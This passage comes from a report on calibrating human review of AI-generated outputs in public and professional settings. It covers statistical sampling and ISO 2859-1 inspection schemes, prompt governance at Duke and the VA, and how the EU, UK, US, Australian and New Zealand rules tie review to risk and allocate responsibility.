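The error rate may not stay at 2%, however, because the supplier can update the model and the ministry can redesign a form. If it rises to 5%, the 300 outputs will contain about 15 errors instead of 6, so the office can set an alert threshold between those two numbers. Checking the sample costs £1,200 a month, compared with £13,200 for checking everything.

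The formula for how often the alarm sounds is in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the chance of finding at most *c* errors among *n* is the sum, for *i* from 0 to *c*, of

(*n* choose *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of finding more than *c*. With a trigger at 11 errors, *c* is 10.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 300 | Chance that the alarm sounds that month |
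|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 4% |
| 3% | 9 | 29% |
| 4% | 12 | 66% |
| 5% | 15 | 89% |

At 2% the office would get a false alarm about once in two years, and at 5% it would probably get a true alarm in the first month. A rise to 4%, which is already above break-even, might take a month or two to detect.

These figures assume that checkers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, a true rate of 5% looks like 3%, and the alarm sounds in only 29% of months. Lowering the trigger to 8 restores some of the lost sensitivity. The alarm would then sound in about 68% of months at a true rate of 5%, and falsely in about 3% of months at a true rate of 2%. A better remedy is to have people check the sample slowly, with the file open, which is practical because the sample is small.

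When the alarm sounds, the office has to decide what to do about the outputs nobody checked. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the usual practice for administrative records, which is to inspect every item from that period and redo the faulty ones. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed tables for this kind of scheme at Bell Telephone Laboratories around 1930. The benefits office would check an average of about 420 outputs a month at a 2% error rate and about 2,960 at 5%, so its checking workload would grow only when the tool got worse. If the office held outputs back until the sample was checked, and the checkers found every error, no more than about 2% of released outputs would be wrong on average, whatever the tool's own error rate.

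Neither condition holds in casework. Caseworkers use a summary the day they get it, and checkers miss errors. After an alarm, the office therefore has to reopen some claims it has already decided, which costs more than checking a summary beforehand.

### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

A single trigger applies the same way every month, although a tool with a year of good results can be checked less than one that failed last month. Manufacturers solved this problem long ago. During the Second World War, the US military needed a way to accept munitions without inspecting every one, and its tables eventually became an international standard, ISO 2859-1. The third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), came out in January.

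The standard applies to a series of batches. The buyer and the supplier agree on an acceptance quality limit, the largest share of faulty items they will tolerate. Tables then give the number of items to inspect in each batch and the number of faulty ones at which the batch fails. Inspection can be normal, tightened or reduced. Compared with normal inspection, tightened inspection usually fails a batch at fewer faults, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample.

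Suppose the benefits office treats each fortnight's 1,500 or so outputs as a batch and sets the limit at 1.5%. The first three columns below come from the tables reproduced in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, and the last two follow from the formula above.

| Level | Outputs checked | Batch passes with | Chance of failing if 2% are wrong | Chance of failing if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 5 errors or fewer | 4% | 60% |
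| Tightened | 125 | 3 errors or fewer | 24% | 88% |
| Reduced | 50 | 3 errors or fewer | 2% | 24% |

The switching rules, as SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts them, are these:

- Inspection starts at normal and moves to tightened when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail.
- It returns to normal after five consecutive batches pass.
- Inspectors stop accepting batches on samples altogether if five batches fail during tightened inspection.
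- It moves from normal to reduced when a running score reaches 30. For sampling plans that allow two or more faults, a batch earns 3 points if it would also have passed under the next stricter limit, and any other result sets the score back to zero. Ten very good batches in a row are therefore enough.
- One failed batch ends reduced inspection.

Two bad fortnights can increase the checking, but it takes about five months of good ones to reduce it. A tool with a 5% error rate from the start would have a 91% chance of moving to tightened inspection within the first five batches, compared with about 1.5% for a tool with a 2% error rate. But once on tightened inspection, a tool with a steady 2% error rate would fail about a quarter of its batches and might never return to normal. An office that accepts 2% should choose the next limit in the tables, 2.5%.

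The standard also has two-stage plans. For the same batch and limit, inspectors first check 80 outputs. They pass the batch if they find 2 errors or fewer, fail it if they find 5 or more, and check another 80 if they find 3 or 4. With a 2% error rate, the office would check about 95 outputs a fortnight on average instead of 125.

The 2026 edition adds skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors skip some randomly chosen batches after consistently good results. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, notes that "supplier" in the standard's switching rules includes internal suppliers, such as one department that passes work to another. ISO (2026) lists records and administrative procedures among the items the standard covers, so an office can reasonably apply it to paperwork. Applying it to text from a language model requires some changes.

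### What has to change for text

ISO intends its scheme for items that one producer makes with one process, and tells users with several processes to apply it to each separately. A fixed prompt on one model version is close to a single process, but an open chat is not, because summaries, letters and savings calculations can have quite different error rates. One sample drawn from all the outputs could pass even if every letter was wrong. If the office tracked ten task types and checked 125 outputs of each, it would check 1,250 of its 1,500 outputs each fortnight. Sampling therefore reduces review a lot for a fixed prompt but very little for a tool with many uses.

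The office also has to define when a batch ends. A new model version or an edited system prompt is in effect a new production process, so the score that qualified the tool for reduced inspection should go back to zero. Otherwise the office would continue reduced inspection before it knew how well the changed tool worked.

Inspectors of machine parts can often use a gauge, but scoring a summary takes judgement, so two people should occasionally score the same outputs to see how often they agree. The office should also count serious errors separately. ISO's scheme sorts faults into classes and makes special provision for critical ones. The office could class the appearance of another claimant's data in a summary as critical, so that one case triggers an investigation regardless of the total number of errors.

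A factory can send a failed batch back to its supplier. The benefits office could run the same files through the same prompt again, but the new summaries would probably contain many of the same mistakes. The office can instead switch to full review, or turn the tool off, until someone has found and fixed the cause.

### A regime for each degree of control

The table gives a starting point for each of the five degrees, assuming that a missed error costs about £200. If mistakes cost more, the break-even rule may call for full review throughout.

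| Degree | Starting regime | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed prompt, run automatically | Full review of the first few hundred live outputs, then sampled review with a trigger | A failed sample, a new model or an edited prompt brings back full review for a time |
| 2. Fixed prompt with fields | The same, with the sample spread over the field values and full review of untested combinations | A free-text box moves the tool to the regime for open chat |
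| 3. Library of editable prompts | Sampled review of tested prompts that users run unchanged; full review when the user has edited the prompt | An edited version that becomes popular gets its own central test |
| 4. Open chat on a system prompt | The user checks every reply that feeds into a decision against the source; a colleague checks a random sample, with extra cases from untested task types | A task type with a measured error rate below break-even moves to sampled review |
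| 5. General-purpose assistant | The same as open chat if the office can see a log; if not, only low-stakes work that the user can check from her own knowledge | Access to a log, or a central test on the office's own files |

Yeh and colleagues describe a similar system at Duke for the prompts that Scout users save, with four stages that depend on how many people use a prompt. A person may use their own saved prompt freely but must validate the output each time. For a prompt shared by up to about five people, the local team must score at least five patient cases, with success rates above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance. For up to about 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs and submit the results to the institute that operates Scout. A prompt open to everyone needs approval from the health system and continued automated checks. By August 2026, staff had saved and used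 752 prompts, and two had completed the last stage.

Duke's thresholds provide little statistical assurance. With five cases, a success rate above 85% means all five succeeded, and a tool with a 45% error rate would do that about 5% of the time. Thirty runs without a failure would still be consistent with an error rate of almost 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. At those stages, the evidence does not justify dropping the user's own check.

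Linking central scrutiny to the number of users still makes economic sense. If checking an output costs £4, a central test on 300 cases costs £1,200, the same as reviewing 300 live replies. That is a poor investment for a prompt that one caseworker uses 20 times. But reviewing every output of a prompt that the whole office uses 5,000 times a year would cost £20,000, so a £1,200 test that allowed sampled review instead would soon pay for itself.

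### Objections to the argument

*Severity matters more than control.* An office should sort its uses by severity before it considers who writes the prompts. Moving from the fixed prompt to the open chat raises the best estimate of the error rate from 2% to 8%, a factor of four, but the harm from a mistake can easily vary by a factor of 20 between a meeting note and a refusal letter. Central control still matters because it lets the office judge in advance how severe the mistakes could be. The office knows what a fixed prompt is for, whereas people can use an open chat for either a meeting note or a refusal letter, and the office only finds out which afterwards.

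*A mistake in a central prompt is repeated in every file it affects.* If the office's prompt mishandles backdated claims, and one file in 50 has one, 800 claimants a year get summaries with the same mistake. Mistakes in users' own prompts would be more scattered. Duke came close to this kind of fault in April 2026, when clinicians evaluating a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of medication doses and added them up incorrectly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error.

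The same incident also shows the advantage of central control. The team told the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, first in the prompt under evaluation, then in the saved version, and finally in Scout's system prompt. This correction reached every user, including those who wrote their own prompts. No faulty output had entered a patient's chart. The benefits office could find repeated mistakes more easily if its checkers recorded the kind of error as well as the number. Six unrelated errors in 300 outputs are expected at a 2% error rate, but six wrong backdated claims point to a fault in the prompt.

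*An expert user may write better prompts than the central office.* Yeh and colleagues think frontline clinicians are best placed to write Scout's reusable prompts. Saved prompts there are also more detailed than one-off ones. The instruction had several parts in 93% of requests that used a saved prompt, compared with 32% of one-off requests. These figures don't show that the answers were better. An expert's prompt may well beat the official one, but the office won't know until someone has checked the replies. It can test these users' prompts and offer the good ones to everyone.

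*Full review of open use is often unrealistic.* In a May 2026 survey of 100 Scout users, respondents described saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient when reviewing charts. Checking each reply thoroughly could use up most of that time. Staff who run out of time are likely to approve replies without checking them carefully, as code reviewers seem to have done when AI tools sped up coding.

Checking the riskiest outputs carefully can then do better than rushing through everything. Suppose 1,000 replies contain 100 errors, and half the errors are in the 250 replies that concern payments or appeals. If reviewers rushed through all 1,000 and caught 30% of the errors, they would find 30. If they read only the 250, they could spend four times as long on each reply, and if they caught 70% of the errors there, they would find 35. This works only if the office can tell which replies are risky, and it misses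 the 50 errors in the other 750 replies. If those errors would also be serious, the office has to narrow what the tool may do.

*Locking the prompts may push staff to tools the office has not approved.* Yeh and colleagues report that when Duke restricted who could write prompts, the work moved into personal documents outside the hospital's oversight. They recommend letting everyone write prompts, logging every use and reviewing a prompt more closely as more people use it. The evidence is thin because it comes from one hospital system and the team that built the tool, and they give no figure for how much work moved. Moving work into personal documents is also different from using an outside chatbot.

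The objection could still be decisive, because a locked, fixed-prompt tool loses its advantage if staff take even a small share of requests to an unapproved chatbot. Suppose the office's locked tool has a 2% error rate, and the chatbot has a 15% error rate and no review. The open chat, with an 8% error rate and full review that catches 60% of errors, leaves errors in 3.2% of outputs. If one request in five moves from the locked tool to the chatbot, 4.6% of outputs overall contain errors. The locked tool does better than the open chat only if fewer than about one request in eleven moves.

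The office would also lose its record of the requests that moved to private accounts. Scout gives each saved prompt an identifier and logs every use with its response, so when the team finds a fault, it can look up who may have received a faulty answer. The benefits office could not do that for a question that a caseworker typed into a private account.

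## What do public rules and professional guidance require?

Laws and official guidance apply to the benefits office's tools, so it cannot decide how much checking to do on cost alone. Most of these texts tie the level of human review to the harm a mistake could do. In New Zealand's guidance for businesses and an ethics opinion for American lawyers, the level also depends on how reliable a tool has proved to be. Under Scottish guidance, writers should check everything. None of the texts below bases the level of review on who writes the prompt, so an office that wants to check an open chat more closely than a fixed-prompt tool has to make that rule itself.

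### Rules that tie review to impact

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a web page with the wording in force since July 2026, says human oversight of these systems must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

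Article 14 sets a fixed amount of review for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration and asylum.

According to SAIG, a website that explains the Act, deployers must assign competent, trained staff to oversight. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, also requires them to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must make sure that input data are relevant and representative, but only to the extent that they control the data. This limit is the closest the Act comes to the idea of central control, and it affects the deployer's duty over data, not the amount of human review.

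These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The date for stand-alone systems had been 2 August 2026.

An open chat is hard to classify under the EU AI Act because the Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose. The Act lists systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits as high-risk, with exceptions for some narrow or preparatory tasks. If the benefits office were in an EU country, it could work out in advance whether its fixed summariser falls into that category. A general assistant has no such purpose until a caseworker types "is this claimant entitled?" Under Article 25, as adopted in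 2024, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Article 25 does not specify whether one employee's prompt counts as such a change, so the office would be wise to state in writing what the assistant is for.

Australia's federal agencies assess each use of AI separately. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (1 December 2025) explains a form that agencies can use to comply with a mandatory government policy. An official rates the likelihood and the consequence of eight kinds of harm, such as unfair discrimination or a breach of privacy, and the highest rating applies to the whole use. If every rating is low, a senior official can approve the use without a full assessment. If any rating is medium or higher, the agency must complete the full assessment,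 narrow the use or abandon it. A governance body must also review any use rated high.

The form could take account of a central test, because a low measured error rate is evidence that harm is unlikely. However, it does not distinguish between tested and untested prompts, and the agency rates the use it intends. If the benefits office described its open chat as "help with drafting", it could give the chat a low rating even though caseworkers also asked about entitlement. The guidance partly addresses this problem, since officials should consider misuse and departures from expected use, and choose the higher rating when they are uncertain. Applied strictly, this would give an open chat the rating of the most serious task staff are likely to use it for.

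The policy excludes "incidental" AI, such as grammar checks and internet searches with AI features. A general-purpose assistant can stop being incidental when a caseworker pastes in a medical letter, without any purchase or announcement that would prompt a new assessment.

*AI in research*, a guide for scientists from the publisher Frontiers, gives the simplest version of the impact rule: "match your level of review to the potential impact if the output is wrong". Any output that supports a formal conclusion or a decision with real consequences counts as high impact and needs independent verification. Researchers who cannot verify an output should use AI only for low-impact work, or not at all. This rule makes sense for a single researcher, who writes her own prompts and rarely has a measured error rate.

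Impact alone is a poor guide for an office that has error-rate data. If a missed error costs £200 in either tool, an impact rule would require the same review for both, but the break-even rule requires full review only for the open chat.

### General chat tools in US veterans' hospitals

In the US, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget also requires federal agencies to keep their AI risk management "proportionate to the anticipated risks". A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's health or safety. High-impact uses need testing before release, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained staff, human oversight, a way to appeal and feedback from users.

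The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, applied the safeguards in these rules to an AI scribe but not to its more open-ended chat tools. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), issued on 11 June, compares the two kinds of tool. The VA was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. It classed the scribe as high-impact and applied all the safeguards. Staff could also use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. The VA did not class these as high-impact, so the safeguards did not apply to them.

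Staff used the chat tools for much the same work as the scribe. The inspectors found 135 prompts in an application that two employees had built for sharing them. They judged 79 to be clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. The VA did not select or evaluate any of these prompts centrally. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool can write a new entry for a patient's record.

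One leader told the inspectors that the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The same federal memorandum supports that aim, since it also requires agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. The VA's classification was therefore a defensible reading of the rule for a tool with no stated clinical purpose. However, a rule based on a tool's purpose works badly when users decide what the tool is for.

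The inspectors did not measure how often the chat tools were wrong, and they reported no harm to a patient. Their evidence for the size of the risk comes from an outside study of AI-written clinical notes, which found invented content at a rate of 1.5% and omissions at 3.5%. The study classed 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as serious enough to affect a patient's care if nobody corrected them. The inspectors also searched the VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. That is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and the VA could not tell which records staff had written with AI.

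The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and documents. They ran standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated, then checked the output against the source. The same product can therefore work almost like a fixed-prompt tool if the organisation supplies and tests the prompts. The VA Office of Inspector General recommended that the VA define which clinical uses of the chat tools it permits, consider giving them the scribe's safeguards, and add AI to its safety monitoring. The VA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two in full, with a target date of April 2027. It plans guidance on testing before release, continuing checks, training and penalties for inappropriate use. The recommendations do not create a standard of care or legal liability.

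The report does not cover scribes that let clinicians edit the note template, which would fall between the VA's two kinds of tool. The company or hospital may have tested the original template, but a doctor who adds "list only the problems discussed today" has changed the prompt and may have caused the scribe to leave out information. A hospital could treat such a scribe like a library of editable prompts and require full review of notes from an edited template until someone has tested that template.

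### Guidance that requires a check of everything

Some guidance sets a single level of review and limits what the tool may be used for. The Scottish Government's *Using large language models (LLMs)*, for people who write public content, tells them to "check everything carefully" and to treat the reply as a first draft. It assumes throughout that the user writes the prompt, and it gives advice on how to write and revise one. It tells writers not to use a language model for legally complex or policy-critical content, for personal or confidential information, or where they cannot check the accuracy of the result.

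The US Council on Criminal Justice, a research and policy organisation, published a framework in 2026 for agencies that buy AI systems. An appendix, *General-Purpose AI Tools in Criminal Justice Settings*, covers tools that staff use informally. The full five-phase assessment is for dedicated systems, but the questions in the first two phases, about the problem the tool should solve and the risks it brings, also apply to an ordinary chatbot once staff use it for case-related work. Any AI-generated content in official work should be "substantively reviewed by the responsible professional".

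Of the texts discussed here, this one separates dedicated from general-purpose tools most clearly. It recommends a policy that lists permitted uses, such as drafting routine letters, and prohibited ones, such as making recommendations about a person's liberty. It also warns agencies that have bought an approved system to check whether staff are using general tools alongside it. The framework is voluntary, and it does not suggest that an agency could relax review of a task after testing it.

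A rule to check every output makes sense for an open chat when nobody has measured the chat's error rate. The rule is harder to defend for a fixed prompt with a long record of good results, and it relies on reviewers staying careful.

### Guidance that counts proven reliability

*Use and outputs*, voluntary guidance for businesses from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), comes closest to the break-even rule. In most situations, it bases the level of review on the "proven level of reliability of the system" and the business's tolerance for the impact of inaccuracy. Reliability corresponds to the error rate in the break-even rule, and tolerance to the cost of a missed error. The guidance has no equivalent of the catch rate, the rule's remaining quantity, although MBIE warns about automation bias.

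MBIE limits how far a tool's reliability can reduce human review. MBIE says a system that suggests films may need no human review, but a person should always be involved in big decisions about money, health or the law. That person can make every final decision or check only the high-risk or low-confidence cases. In MBIE's example of fraud detection, the software scans all transactions and an analyst decides on the ones it flags.

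The word "proven" in MBIE's guidance is important for a tool with open prompts. The benefits office has some proof for summaries and timelines, based on the testers' prompts, but none for letters that refuse a claim. Under a strict reading, the guidance would allow lighter review of summaries and timelines but not of the letters. But MBIE does not explain what counts as proof, and a business could easily treat a supplier's general test scores as proof for every task.

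MBIE illustrates the danger with an imaginary consultancy. An employee asks a chatbot for a summary of recent research and, after a light review, includes a striking statistic from it in a client's report. The client finds that the source does not exist. The firm then requires someone with subject knowledge to review all AI output and verify every citation. In a real firm, earlier testing would not have covered the consultant's request, because he chose it himself.

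The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, makes a similar allowance in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which says that the amount of review a lawyer owes depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has already checked its summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. This is one of the few official texts that let a test replace some of the review. The opinion is advisory, since each state enforces its own rules of conduct. It doesn't specify how many contracts to test, and finding no errors in a few dozen would prove little. The allowance covers only the task the lawyer tested, so a new question about the same contracts would need its own check.

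In June 2024, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm must supervise its business whatever tools it uses, but the notice does not specify how much review AI output needs or set a separate rule for prompts that staff write.

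The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK Government, 2025), dated 10 February 2025, gives UK public bodies more detailed advice. It bases the level of human involvement a system needs on the complexity of the output, its potential impact and the specialist knowledge required. Under the Playbook, people must validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. The Playbook is guidance, which departments apply alongside their own policies.

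The Playbook does allow testing to replace review where a person cannot check each reply in time, as with a public chatbot. The organisation should then test the product fully before release, check the live tool regularly and let users report problems. The Playbook does not require evidence that the tests cover what the public will ask, even though a public chatbot with open prompts is the hardest kind of tool to test fully. Department for Business and Trade staff dealt with this problem by leaving free text out of their funding tool.

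UK data protection law may also require that a person make the decision. When the Playbook came out, the law generally prohibited fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened this rule but kept stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A caseworker who decides a disability claim after reading an AI summary may satisfy a requirement for human involvement without having checked the summary. The Playbook therefore asks for "meaningful" human input, and departments should document what the person will consider besides the AI output.

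### The texts side by side

| Text | Date and force | What sets the level of review | Treats open-prompt tools differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted in 2024; binding, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Risk, autonomy and context of use | No |
| US Office of Management and Budget memorandum | April 2025; binding on federal agencies | Anticipated risk, with set safeguards for high-impact uses | No |
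| Digital Transformation Agency | December 2025; guidance on meeting a mandatory policy | Likelihood and consequence of harm | No, though the policy leaves out incidental use |
| UK Government | February 2025; guidance | Complexity, impact and specialist knowledge | No, but it allows testing to replace review of instant replies |
| Scottish Government | Guidance for writers | Nothing, since writers check everything | No; it assumes that users write the prompts |
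| Council on Criminal Justice | 2026; voluntary | Nothing, since a professional reviews all official work | Partly, through separate advice on general-purpose tools |
| MBIE | Voluntary | Proven reliability and tolerance for inaccuracy | Only indirectly, because untested prompts have no proven reliability |
| American Bar Association, Opinion 512 | July 2024; advisory | The tool and the task, including earlier tests | Only indirectly, in the same way |
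| FINRA, Notice 24-09 | June 2024; reminder of binding rules | Nothing specific to AI | No |
| *AI in research* | Voluntary | Impact | No |

### Who is responsible when the user's own prompt causes the error?

Suppose the caseworker who asked for everything since March had forgotten that the claimant moved in February. The caseworker relies on the summary, and the office stops a payment by mistake. Who counts as responsible for the mistake depends on who is asking.

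The office is responsible to the claimant for decisions made with AI. The UK Government says responsibility for any output or decision that AI supports "always rests with the public organisation". MBIE holds businesses responsible for their decisions whatever technology they use. Australian agencies should ensure that the agency or the official who makes the decision remains accountable, and that people have the same review rights as they would without AI. A claimant who appeals does not have to show whether the fault lay in the model, the system prompt or the caseworker's question.

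The organisation can also be responsible when a member of the public writes the prompt. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly answered the passenger's question about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, holding that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere. The passenger had asked an ordinary question, and a deployer might have a better defence if a user had left out an essential fact. But relying on that would be unwise with the public, who often do not know which facts matter.

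Guidance also makes users within the organisation responsible for the output. The Playbook says end users should take responsibility for it, the Scottish Government makes writers responsible for the accuracy of whatever they publish, and the Council on Criminal Justice assigns the review to the professional in charge of the work. Professional rules can go further and penalise the individual, as happened to the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*.

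An employer has to decide what it can fairly expect of the user. The caseworker in the example knew the claim and could have opened the file, so some of the fault is hers if she had the time and training to do so. If she had asked for a permitted and tested type of summary and the tool had invented an address, the office's choice of tool would be the main cause. If she had asked whether the claimant was still entitled, the blame would depend on whether the office had told staff not to use the chat for that. An office has little ground for blaming her if it had no list of permitted uses, or if its logs showed for months that caseworkers asked about entitlement. Making users responsible without giving them the means to check shifts the blame without correcting the errors, a fault Green found in other oversight policies.

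The supplier's share of responsibility usually depends on the contract. The Playbook advises public bodies to define responsibilities and liability in detail in the contract. The Digital Transformation Agency also advises buyers to establish how the supplier handles new model versions and who is accountable if the product fails. An office can reasonably hold a supplier to its claims about the model, but the supplier will probably resist liability for a prompt it never saw. An office that lets staff write their own prompts should therefore expect to bear most of the cost of mistakes in them.

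All of this depends on a record of what the user typed. Under the Scottish guidance, writers should keep their prompts and outputs. The Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to be able to identify whether someone used AI, for what purpose, who reviewed the result and how. In Australia, prompts and raw outputs may be official records that an agency must not destroy. The VA could not identify AI-written notes, so it could not have traced a faulty prompt to the affected patients. At the benefits office, a log linking each reply to the claim would show whether the tool left out the change of address or the caseworker never asked for it.
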